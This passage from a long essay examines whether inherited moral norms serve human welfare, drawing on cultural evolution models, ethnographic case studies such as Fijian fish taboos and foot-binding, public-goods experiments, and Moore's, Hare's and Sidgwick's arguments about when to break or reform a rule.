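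These results depend on what makes people switch rules. If the shepherds experimented more often when they were doing badly, they might well end up with the better rule. The long-run outcome can also be much too far off to matter. In a town of thousands, the chance of nearly two thirds of the people trying a new rule in the same year is so small that the town will in effect keep whatever rule it has. The models are therefore more informative about small groups, which can change by accident within a few generations. They give no general reason to expect accidents to improve the rules.

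### Rules that suit the people who enforce them

In all of these models, people are interchangeable. In Henrich and Boyd's model, everyone who punishes gives up the same amount to do so, and nobody punishes to encourage behaviour that benefits them personally. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, think this is why any behaviour can become a norm in such models. They argue that people can usually tell how others' behaviour affects them, and that they use force, rewards, reputation and even deception to encourage behaviour that benefits them. Since some people have far more power to do this than others, we should expect the content of a rule to reflect who was able to enforce what.

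Mill had made a similar point about class interest, and Singh and colleagues add evidence from anthropology and history. A 1960 study of Malagasy taboos recorded 39 household rules on authority, most of them about how a man's wife and children had to treat him. Children could not eat before their father did, and could not bring a case against him even if he was in the wrong. Among the Aranda of Australia, taboos reserved the best foods for the elders, especially the older men.

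A defender of these customs might say that respect for elders keeps families together. To test this explanation against the one based on power, we need cases where power differs but little else does. In the Kachin hills of Burma, some networks of villages treated all lineages as equals. Villagers owed their headmen no tribute, and the compensation for an offence was the same whatever the victim's rank. In other networks, where a chief ruled, villagers had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and an offence against someone of high rank required more compensation.

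Merchant and pirate ships provide another comparison. A merchant ship's owner hired a captain, and the law allowed the captain to use force, so the rules on board were autocratic and favoured him. Pirates owned their ships jointly, and no law backed one man's use of force against the rest. Their rules were more democratic, and they shared more. Both groups needed discipline at sea, so it is hard to explain the difference by what a crew needs to function.

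The most telling case is the mit'a, a system of compulsory labour in the Andes. Under the Incas it supported the king and the priesthood, but it also provided public works and a good postal service. The Spanish kept it and made each community send a seventh of its adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The custom was old and familiar, but it became much harsher when it passed to rulers who had less in common with the people they ruled.

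Singh and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their hypothesis, and many of them have the same weakness as Sidgwick's examples, since we don't know how many other cases would fit less well. Rules also create power, because a chief who receives part of every animal can feed more followers and enforce more rules, so a correlation between unequal power and unequal rules doesn't show which came first. Cases where something outside the rules changes the balance of power are more informative. When young men among the Enga of Papua New Guinea got shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s, the institutions that had regulated warfare broke down, although leaders later began to restore order.

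The theory also explains how people can make good rules. When they have similar amounts of power, they can recognise what would benefit them all and enforce it together. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey spent ten years developing a system to prevent overfishing and quarrels. They drew lots for fishing spots, moved between them regularly, and dealt with violations mainly through social pressure in the coffee house. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs banned borrowing horses without asking and announced that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped.

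These people knew what their rules were for, so Hayek was wrong if he thought useful rules almost always arise without anyone understanding them. Such understanding should also help people abandon bad rules. Villagers who noticed that their feasts did more harm than good could agree to stop giving them and to stop punishing those who refused. A harmful rule is therefore most likely to last where people can't see the harm or can't organise a change, or where someone powerful benefits from the rule.

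### What competition between groups can correct

Defenders of cultural group selection reply to the argument from punishment that if punishment can sustain many different rules, different villages will settle on different ones. They argue that villages with better rules will then grow faster, win more wars or attract more imitators, and the worst rules will disappear. Henrich and Boyd showed only that cooperation could be stable, and relied on selection between groups to explain why it became common.

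This kind of competition avoids the usual free-rider problem. In a village that has adopted the common fold, a shepherd who leaves it gets 6 instead of 10, so selection within the village doesn't work against the better rule. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, write that nearly all evolutionary biologists would expect group selection to matter where there are several stable outcomes, though many doubt it can sustain individual sacrifice.

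This is a good reason to expect that rules like the feasts, which harm everybody, will not last everywhere. It is less clear how a better rule would spread between villages. Henrich and Boyd cite a model in which a beneficial rule spreads by imitation fairly quickly from a single group to its neighbours. But a shepherd who admires the next village's fold and tries it alone will get 0. Either most of his neighbours would have to copy it at about the same time, or families who already followed the rule would have to found a new village.

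Selection is very slow if a better rule can spread only after groups without it break up. Richerson and colleagues report that fighting among clans in Highland New Guinea fairly often broke up the losing clan, though most of its members survived and joined other clans. Suppose one clan in a hundred has a better rule. Suppose also that in each 25-year generation, a tenth of the clans without the rule break up, none of those with it do, and the surviving clans divide at equal rates to replace those lost. The better rule would take about 44 generations, or 1,100 years, to reach half the clans. A new crop or weapon could make the rule useless long before then.

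Competition also rewards success at the expense of outsiders. The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, had different customs of bridewealth, the payments a groom's family makes to the bride's. According to Richerson and colleagues, the Nuer customs helped maintain larger tribes, which could send more men to fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory and absorbed many Dinka lineages. The Nuer customs spread because they brought more fighters together, which does not show that Nuer marriages were happier. A utilitarian would also have to count whatever the Dinka lost.

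A strong group can also be bad for its own members. Suppose a ruler taxes 1,000 peasants to fund an army. Each peasant loses 3 units of welfare, while the ruler and his officers gain 2,000 units between them. Total welfare falls by 1,000 units, but the state is now more likely to defeat its neighbours and impose its taxes on them. Competition would then spread a rule that makes most people worse off, including most people on the winning side.

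Imitation can do the same if the people who choose which rules to copy are not the people harmed by them. After the American Civil War, southern states copied racial segregation laws from one another until such laws were common across the region. Singh and colleagues suggest that the laws spread because they served the people with the power to make them. Powerful people may also refuse to copy rules that would help everyone else. Singh and colleagues cite the argument that Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph I of Austria blocked factories and railways because they feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against them.

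Sometimes rulers take so much that their state collapses. In Sierra Leone, two successive prime ministers imposed taxes that discouraged production, while schools and roads fell apart. One of them feared an uprising and replaced the army with private units loyal to him. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them. The bad rules helped destroy the state, but only after people had lived under them for years, and a state's collapse does not ensure that better rules will follow.

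## What studies of actual norms show

Models and historical examples show that harmful rules can last, but not how common such rules are. To find out, researchers have to study real norms. It is hard to show that a norm makes people better off, because that requires knowing how everyone it affects would have fared without it. Most studies measure something easier, such as whether a custom prevents one kind of illness or whether people approve of it.

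### Fish taboos in Fiji

Some of the best evidence for a useful norm comes from three villages on Yasawa, an outer island of Fiji, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Large predatory fish there can carry ciguatera toxins, which come from microscopic sea organisms and build up along the food chain. The toxins cause diarrhoea and nerve symptoms that can last for months, and they can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010) interviewed a random sample of 60 adults for *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, and 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning.

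Custom forbids pregnant women to eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, the most toxic of the 17 foods the researchers asked about. More than 87 per cent of women said that these were taboo in pregnancy, while fewer than 5 per cent said the same of yams, fruit or cassava. The researchers then asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and when they had fallen ill from fish.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Poisonings per 100 women per year |
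|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 |
| Pregnant | 4.3 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 |

The rate was still about 30 per cent below normal in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy. Many women can't stand the smell of fish in the first three months, which might explain a lower rate then without any taboo, but this aversion had passed by the last 28 weeks.

On average, the women had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference, they prevented 2.7 × 0.027 poisonings per woman during pregnancy and 4.7 × 0.043 during breastfeeding. The total is about 0.27, or roughly one poisoning for every four women, at times when it could also have hurt a child. Preventing these poisonings seems worth giving up turtle and moray eel, which the villagers prize, since women could still eat most kinds of fish.

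We can't be sure that the taboos caused the difference. Nearly every woman observed them, so the researchers couldn't compare these women with a group who didn't, and mothers may also be more careful about food in other ways. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge this, and point out that women crave fish while breastfeeding, so loss of appetite is unlikely to explain why the rate was lowest then.

The women learned the taboos mainly from their mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. Almost a quarter had learned from *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected in the villages for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. If daughters copied only their mothers, small mistakes would pile up over the generations, but some can correct what they learned at home by listening to a woman who knows more. This process doesn't require one village to outcompete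 another, so the taboos, like the manioc method, give little support to Hayek's claim about competition between groups.

The same villages also had useless taboos. About a fifth of the women avoided pork, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Women who avoided freshwater eels gave the usual answer about the other foods 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the rest. They had apparently learned the taboos less well and extended the rule about moray eels to a similar-looking animal. Sidgwick had suggested that a harmful rule might arise through this kind of mistaken analogy with a useful one.

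### Taboos that protect nobody

Food taboos elsewhere are often less helpful. In fishing households in Indonesia's Komodo district, mothers withhold fish from infants and young children because they believe it causes allergies and upset stomachs. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that in the wet season 32 per cent of mothers ate fish when their child did not. These children miss one of the most nutritious foods available to them. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape who avoid fish, potatoes and peaches, and notes that nobody has established a link between these foods and the illnesses the women fear. According to *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana, such prohibitions usually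 conflict with medical advice.

Other taboos benefit some people at the expense of others. The review *Food taboos* describes peoples of Papua New Guinea who forbid women to eat fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruits. It notes that part of a society may use taboos to keep certain foods for itself.

A closer parallel to Fiji comes from Colombia, where pregnant Sikuani women avoid large, carnivorous fish. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* suggests that the custom may be connected with the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in these fish. But pesticides are recent. If the custom predates them, they can't explain how it arose, even if it now protects women from them.

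The Fijian taboos therefore show what custom can achieve, but they are not typical. A researcher who had studied Komodo first might have concluded that food taboos endanger children.

### Spices and infection

For years, spicy food was a favourite example of a custom that protects people without their knowing it. In 1998, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman of Cornell University examined 43 spices and traditional cookbooks from 36 countries (*Eat a Peach Spice Trade*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2014). Many spices kill bacteria or slow their growth, food spoils faster in the heat, and cooks in hot countries use more spices. Billing and Sherman concluded that spicy cooking protects people from food poisoning. Henrich and Henrich cited the theory as a parallel to their own findings.

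Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021), in *Why do hot countries have spicy food?*, used 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines to test whether temperature explains how much spice people use. They confirmed that hot countries have spicier food, but neighbouring countries tend to share both a climate and a way of cooking. Cooks in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, for example, may have inherited the same tradition of mild food, so the three countries may not be independent evidence that cold places favour it. When the researchers accounted for shared ancestry and location, temperature no longer explained spice use.

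They also found that people use more spices where food-borne illness is common. But people also use more spices where mosquito-borne diseases are common, and even where fatal car accidents are, which spices cannot prevent. Poverty is a likelier explanation, since poorer countries have more of all these dangers and also use more spices per recipe. Vinegar and alcohol kill microbes too, but cooks did not use them more where the risk of infection was higher.

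Spices may still protect some people from some infections, but the worldwide pattern does not establish the custom's purpose. Sidgwick's comparisons between societies have the same weakness, because he could not separate the effects of a people's circumstances from what they had learned from their neighbours. The Fijian study avoids this problem by comparing the same women at different times of their lives.

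### Cattle disputes in Shasta County

Moral rules mostly concern how people treat one another, so we can learn only a little about them from studies of food. In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson studied a rule about neighbours in Shasta County, a ranching area of northern California. On land the law classed as "open range", a rancher was usually not liable for damage his cattle did when they strayed onto a neighbour's unfenced land. On "closed range", he was liable.

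Ellickson found that the neighbours mostly ignored this distinction. On both kinds of land, they believed a good neighbour controls his animals and makes up for any damage they do. Someone who found a stray cow would phone its owner, and perhaps feed it until he came. People put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of favours owed. They gossiped about a persistently careless rancher, then threatened to harm his animals, but hardly ever went to court.

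Such a norm could benefit everyone, because a rancher can usually watch one herd for less than it would cost all his neighbours to fence their gardens, and a phone call costs less than a lawsuit. In the book, Ellickson restated his hypothesis, proposing that the norms of close-knit groups maximise their members' total welfare, not just their wealth.

Ellickson's fieldwork is good evidence that people can keep order with little help from the law, but he did not measure anyone's welfare or compare Shasta County with a county that had a different norm. He used an argument about costs to infer that the norm was efficient. His earlier evidence about whaling has a similar gap. Whalers had sensible rules about which ship owned a harpooned whale, and these varied with how each species behaved when hunted. But no rule limited how many whales they killed, so the norms did not protect the whales and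 did little for later whalers.

The legal scholar Eric Posner criticised the hypothesis in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996), arguing that even close-knit groups often have inefficient norms because their members lack information, bargain strategically and adjust slowly when conditions change. For example, if the ranchers in a valley share the cost of fences according to how many cattle each owns, and half of them then switch to growing walnuts, the old rule may become a poor one. But nobody has the authority to repeal it, and each side will hold out for a replacement that favours itself.

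Ellickson could reply that he predicted only a tendency. But a tendency is difficult to test, particularly if defenders of the hypothesis can respond to a harmful norm by saying that the group was not really close-knit. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate how close-knit the groups were before anyone looked at their norms.

### What sixty societies approve of

In a much broader study, *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies to find out whether people everywhere approve of the same seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting possession. They regard each as a solution to a problem of cooperation. Of the 3,460 paragraphs they read, 761 contained evidence about whether people considered the behaviour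 good or bad. These paragraphs gave 962 observations, and people approved of the behaviour in 961 of them.

The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where one ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described people approving of respect for property.

This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but it is weaker than it looks from the count of 961 out of 962. Coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval, so approval was much easier to find than disapproval. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed only moderately with two of the authors before they discussed their differences. The records also contained evidence about an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. A society's records might omit the others because everyone there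 took them for granted, or because nobody cared about them.

The study also measures approval of behaviour, not its effects on people. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity and going to war for one's group as a form of loyalty. They cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. Revenge may do good where there are no courts by deterring some killers, but people can also go on dying in a feud long after the first offence. To learn which effect is larger, we would have to compare deaths with and without the norm. Likewise, a servant's deference to a cruel master counts as evidence of cooperation, whether or not he would be better off disobeying.

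### Punishing generous people

Communities need some way to enforce their norms, and experiments show that enforcement can be wasteful. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same game for real money. In groups of four, each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group earned 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each player finished the round with 32 tokens. A player who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything finished with 44.

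The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds in which players could punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. A player could give up one token to take three from someone else. Punishment worked very well in some cities but had no benefit in others.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
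| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The main reason was that players in some cities also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. The more they did this, the less their groups cooperated. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise contributions. Revenge seems to have been one motive, since players who lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next.

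Under the rules of the game, if everyone contributes *c* tokens, each player earns 20 − *c* + 1.6*c*, or 20 + 0.6*c*. The 8.7-token increase in contributions in Boston therefore raised earnings by about 5.2 tokens per player in each round, before subtracting the tokens lost to punishment. Each act of punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the gain would disappear if the average player punished 1.3 times per round. In Muscat contributions did not rise at all, so punishment only reduced the players' earnings.

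Herrmann and colleagues found less punishment of cooperators in countries where people strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was stronger. This is a correlation among a small number of countries, and many other things vary with the rule of law. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that informal punishment works best where courts are weak.

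The players were students and did not know who had punished them, whereas a villager usually knows who has stopped speaking to him. But *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults in 15 varied populations, and in several of these populations some people were also willing to punish others for being too generous.

### Foot-binding and other harmful customs

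Foot-binding, which Chinese families practised for about a thousand years, is a clear example of a harmful norm. Families broke young girls' feet and bound them to keep them small, which caused great pain, frequent infections and lifelong disability. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that the practice persisted as a marriage convention. Once most families expected a bride to have bound feet, parents who refused to bind their daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried, even if they hated the practice.

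Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This gave girls with unbound feet potential husbands, so parents could leave a daughter's feet unbound without giving up her chance of marriage. Mackie reports that in Dingxian, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899, and to practically none by 1919.

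The speed of the change suggests that many parents had never valued foot-binding for its own sake. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed about 1,800 elderly women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), offer another explanation. They argue that families bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at hand work such as spinning, and that the custom declined because factory-made cloth made this work less valuable. If they are right, foot-binding did bring families some income, and the pledges may have mattered less than Mackie thought. On either account, the girls bore the harm and had no say in whether their feet were bound.

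The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many more cases in *Sick Societies* (1992), because he thought his colleagues were too quick to assume that any lasting custom serves a purpose. At weddings among the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, several of the groom's male relatives had sex with the bride, because they believed semen made women fertile. The custom led to infections that left many women infertile. The Marind-anim kept up their numbers by kidnapping children in raids on their neighbours. An observer who judged their customs by the group's survival would have thought them successful, although they harmed both the brides and the neighbours.

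Edgerton refuted the assumption that lasting customs are always useful. But he looked for harmful customs, and defenders of custom have usually looked for useful ones, so we can't estimate what proportion are harmful from his examples alone or by combining them with theirs.

### How fast clans replaced one another

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to study how quickly competition between groups might remove harmful norms. They estimated what percentage of clans broke up in each 25-year generation. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the rates ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7.

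If clans with a better norm never broke up and a tenth of the other clans did in each generation, the norm would take about 1,100 years to spread from one clan in a hundred to half of all clans. The times below are based on measured breakup rates and the same assumption about clans with the norm.

| Clans without the norm that break up per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
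| 1.6% | 285 | about 7,100 |
| 16.7% | 25 | about 630 |
| 31.3% | 12 | about 310 |

These figures are optimistic, because a good norm won't save a clan from every defeat. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that the process would take at least 500 to 1,000 years, so it can't explain customs that changed within a few generations, such as foot-binding. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the records also contained little information about the winning clans' customs. The records show that selection could have acted, but not that it favoured any particular norm.

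Turchin also objects that selection between cultures was very weak in New Guinea, despite the constant fighting. Neighbouring clans usually spoke the same language and shared much of their culture, so few customs disappeared when one clan broke up. New Guinea also has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced one another.

The fighting itself also did harm. Turchin cites an estimate that war killed 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the study. Any improvement in norms that resulted from the fighting would have to be very large to outweigh so many deaths.

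### Raiding norms in northern Kenya

The most direct test of cultural group selection comes from four herding peoples in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They compete for water and pasture and raid one another for cattle. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave, and used the answers to calculate F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups.

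F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and territorial sections of the same people. By the rule for when a norm can spread despite disadvantaging its followers, the benefit to the group would have to be about 4 to 10 times the loss to followers for selection between peoples to favour the norm. For selection between clans, it would have to be at least 16 times the loss, and in some cases about 500 times. The F_ST values are averages over many norms, so they apply only roughly to any one of them. But they are much larger than the corresponding genetic values. Among 27 neighbouring peoples in the Congo, for example, the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

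Handley and Mathew also told people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another people. If group selection had shaped these norms, people should feel obliged to help those who are culturally similar to them. The answers fit this prediction. When F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse helping fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

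Other theories can explain part of this pattern. People may simply know and trust those who live nearby. Handley and Mathew found that distance had no significant effect once they took culture into account, but the two were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. People's responses to the stories also show only what they called right, which may differ from what they do when their own cattle need water.

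The study provides good evidence that competition has influenced these norms, but it does not show that the norms are good. Each Turkana herder benefits from a rule that protects his cattle from nearly a million other Turkana. The same code encourages him to raid other peoples, who have similar norms. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders understand these costs, and their elders periodically try to negotiate peace, yet the raiding norms persist. A general ban on raiding would probably make all four peoples better off, but if only one of them gave up raiding, it might just become an easier target.

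The Rendille and Samburu have kept the peace. The Rendille, who are fewer and weaker, endorsed helping a Samburu more often than helping a Rendille of another clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this exception by deliberation. If so, people who understood what they had to gain created a norm that selection between groups had not.

Competition between groups can increase cooperation within them even without violence. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes an experiment in which players contributed far more to their own group when groups competed, and earned more on average. But players in a laboratory don't risk losing their herds or their lives, so the result is better evidence about rival firms than about rival herders.

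### Measuring welfare directly

These cases suggest that norms serve welfare best when the people who shape them also suffer from their failures and can see what went wrong. Mothers in Komodo want healthy children as much as mothers in Fiji do, but caring about the outcome is not enough. Toxic fish make adults ill soon after a meal, so the Fijians know which kinds are dangerous, whereas a child who gets too little fish may just grow more slowly, which is harder to notice. The harm of foot-binding was obvious, but it fell on girls who could not change the rule. Raiding norms hurt outsiders, who have no say in them, and no group can safely abandon raiding unless others do too. This pattern fits Mill's account of when a society can learn from experience, but researchers chose all these cases for other reasons, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

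A direct test would start by drawing norms at random from ethnographic records like those Curry and colleagues used, before anyone assessed the norms' effects. Researchers could then look for places where people gave up a norm at different times, and compare their health, income and life satisfaction before and after. Imposing a harmful custom would be unethical, but researchers could randomise the order in which villages receive help to abandon one.

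Suppose that 100 villages want help to end a costly marriage custom. Half receive it now and the rest in five years. On a scale from 0 to 10, young women's average satisfaction rises from 5.0 to 6.2 in the first villages and from 5.0 to 5.4 in those still waiting. The best estimate of how much ending the custom raised their satisfaction is the difference between these changes, 0.8 points. If the same calculation shows a loss of 0.1 points for older relatives, and a typical village has 200 young women and 600 older relatives, the total gain is 200 × 0.8 − 600 × 0.1, or 100 points per village. The researchers would also have to interview people in neighbouring villages, who may find it harder or easier to marry as a result.

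Such a trial would still have limits. Villages that ask for help may be those where the custom was already doing the most harm, and effects on children could take twenty years to appear. Each trial would also test only one norm, so estimating how often inherited rules do more good than harm would take dozens of trials.

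## When a received rule should be set aside

Trials like these would take decades, and people have to make decisions in the meantime. Suppose Ted believes that keeping promises generally does a great deal of good, but that keeping this particular promise would do harm. He has to decide whether to make an exception. His neighbour Ann thinks the village's rule about promises is too strict, and she has to decide whether to try to change it. Ted could be right to make an exception even if Ann is wrong about the rule, and vice versa.

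### Moore's argument against exceptions

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that people in Ted's position should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised. He thought our duty is to do whatever produces the most good, so he accepted that breaking such a rule is sometimes best, but he argued that we can never know when.

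If keeping promises does good in the great majority of cases, Ted has strong evidence against breaking this one before he looks at the details. Moore doubted that anyone could estimate the effects in a single case well enough to outweigh that evidence. He added that people usually consider breaking a rule only when it would get them something they want, which biases their judgement.

Moore also argued that even a justified exception sets a bad example. Other people will notice how much Ted's conduct resembles ordinary promise-breaking and overlook the circumstances that justified it. Ted will also find it easier to approve of the next breach. Moore even thought it right to punish someone whose breach did good, because leniency would encourage others to commit harmful breaches.

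### The arithmetic of exceptions

We can use some invented figures to see how strong this argument is. Suppose Ted faces 1,000 decisions about whether to keep a promise, and breaking it would be better in 50 of them. He spots 40 of these true exceptions (80 per cent), but he also mistakes 190 of the 950 ordinary cases (20 per cent) for exceptions. Of the 230 cases that look to him like exceptions, only about 17 per cent are real.

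Let G be the average gain from breaking a promise when he is right, and L the average loss when he is wrong. If he breaks every promise he thinks is an exception, he gains 40G and loses 190L. This is better than always keeping his word only if G is more than 4.75 (190/40) times L.

More generally, let *e* be the proportion of cases that are true exceptions, *h* the proportion of these that he spots, and *f* the proportion of ordinary cases that he misjudges. Breaking the rule pays only if

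G/L > *f*(1 − *e*)/(*he*).

With *e* still at 5 per cent, better judgement changes the answer as follows.

| True exceptions spotted | Ordinary cases misjudged | Apparent exceptions that are real | Gain needed per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 4.75 |
| 100% | 20% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.21 |

Learning to spot every true exception helps Ted only slightly. Misjudging fewer ordinary cases helps him much more, because there are so many of them. If bias from wanting the money makes him misjudge 40 per cent of ordinary cases instead of 20, the gain has to be 9.5 times L. Moore's point about example can be added to the 20 per cent case. If every breach, justified or not, does further harm equal to half of L by encouraging other people, Ted's 230 breaches add 115L to the losses, and the gain has to be about 7.6 times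 L.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to decisions in general. Araki's *Reliability of Decision Making* (1990) describes how R. A. Heiner studied the gap between a problem's difficulty and a person's competence to use the information they have about it. Heiner derived a "reliability condition" from this, a test of whether someone is reliable enough to benefit from a wider choice of actions.

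The figures support Moore's caution but not his conclusion that we should never break a useful rule. He compared the chance that the rule is right with the chance that we are, and left out how much is at stake. If a lie might save a life, and an unnecessary lie would lead only to an awkward apology, Ted should lie even if he is probably wrong about the danger. In other cases we are very unlikely to be mistaken, as when a mother breaks a promise to meet a friend because her child has stopped breathing.

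Moore could reply that people already make exceptions for emergencies, so the rule they generally practise includes those exceptions. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes his advice much less strict than it sounds. The advice then mainly rules out exceptions that other people would not recognise, which are the ones Ted is most likely to have invented for his own benefit.

### Hare's two levels of thinking

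Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, gave a less rigid answer. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they put these principles aside and look for a judgement they could accept no matter which of the affected people they were. Hare argued that critical thinking leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism.

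Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could work out the best act in an instant and would need no principles. He placed a "prole" at the other extreme, who can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Hare thought that everyone resembles both at different times. He held that the best principles to teach are those that lead people to act most nearly as the archangel would.

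Hare did not want people to think critically whenever a rule seemed inconvenient. They are often stressed and short of time, and they may "cook" the calculation to suit themselves. A man who lies to get out of trouble easily persuades himself that the lie helps him a lot and does others little harm. But Hare thought critical thinking was necessary when two principles conflict, because intuition can't settle a conflict between intuitions.

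Hare illustrated the choice of principles with seat belts. If wearing one reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 per cent, it is rational to always wear one, even though we can easily imagine a driver whose belt traps him in a burning car. Hare accused novelists and philosophers of rejecting good principles because of rare cases like this. He wanted them to consider how often such cases occur as well as how bad they are.

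The seat-belt comparison makes moral exceptions seem harder to recognise than they often are. A driver cannot know beforehand what kind of collision he will have, so a feeling that he would be safer without a belt today is no evidence that he would be. *h* and *f* in the formula are then equal, and the gain has to be 19 times the loss. But Ted usually knows something about who needs his help and what will happen if he doesn't turn up. The example is therefore a good argument for teaching a simple rule, but a weaker one for keeping to it when we have good evidence about a particular case.

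Hare said that philosophy can't settle when we should think like archangels, because that depends on how far each of us can trust our own powers. Sidgwick had likewise left open whether people with unusual prudence and self-control should be exempt from some ordinary rules. The table suggests that such people exist, since someone who misjudges only 1 per cent of ordinary cases should usually act on his own judgement. But a man who distorts his calculations to suit himself can also distort his estimate of how reliable he is. He would do better to ask someone who has nothing to gain from breaking the rule.

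Hare also thought people should still feel guilty when they break a rule for good reasons. He imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards about it. He would be sure that he was right to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he didn't. Hare's view is sensible because someone who hates lying will lie only when the gain seems large. Judging by the figures, that is roughly the right policy for a person who often misjudges. Ross thought a promise outweighs a small gain because promises matter in themselves, and Hare could recommend much the same behaviour to people who can't estimate small gains accurately.

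Some of Moore's admirers took the opposite course. In his 1938 memoir *My Early Beliefs*, quoted on the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, the economist John Maynard Keynes recalled that he and his friends had accepted Moore's ideas about what is good but discarded his morals. They claimed to have the wisdom and self-control to judge every case on its merits. Keynes later thought they had relied on a "disastrously mistaken" view of human nature, in which people were already rational and decent enough to do without traditional rules. But he also wrote that he was still an "immoralist" and always would be. His memoir gives more reason not to release everyone from the rules than to think his own exceptions turned out badly.

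### Changing the rule for everyone

An exception to a rule can amount to a reform of the rule. Sidgwick gave the example of a man who lies when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie misleads a person who should not have the information. If such lies make people distrust what voters say about their votes, that only helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so anyone who accepts them is proposing a more complicated rule about lying for everyone to follow.

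Mill welcomed improvements of this kind, and thought people could keep making them indefinitely. Sidgwick agreed that utilitarians should improve the received rules, but he was more worried about the side effects of trying. Other people may shun the reformer, which hurts him and reduces his power to do good in other ways. The new rule may be too subtle for most people, or demand more self-control than they have. People who see him break the old rule may learn to break it too without adopting the new one, since it is "easier to pull down than to build up". They may also lose some respect for other rules. The reformer may weaken his own good habits, which depend partly on sharing other people's moral feelings.

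It can therefore be a mistake to campaign for a better rule. Suppose the new rule would raise a village's welfare by 20 units a year, but a failed campaign would weaken the old rule and lower welfare by 10. The campaign's expected value is −1 (6 − 7) if it has a 30 per cent chance of success, and +2 (8 − 6) if it has a 40 per cent chance. For this reason, Sidgwick advised some reformers to wait until people had begun to doubt the old rule. But people often begin to doubt a rule because somebody has criticised it, so if every reformer waited, a bad rule might last indefinitely.

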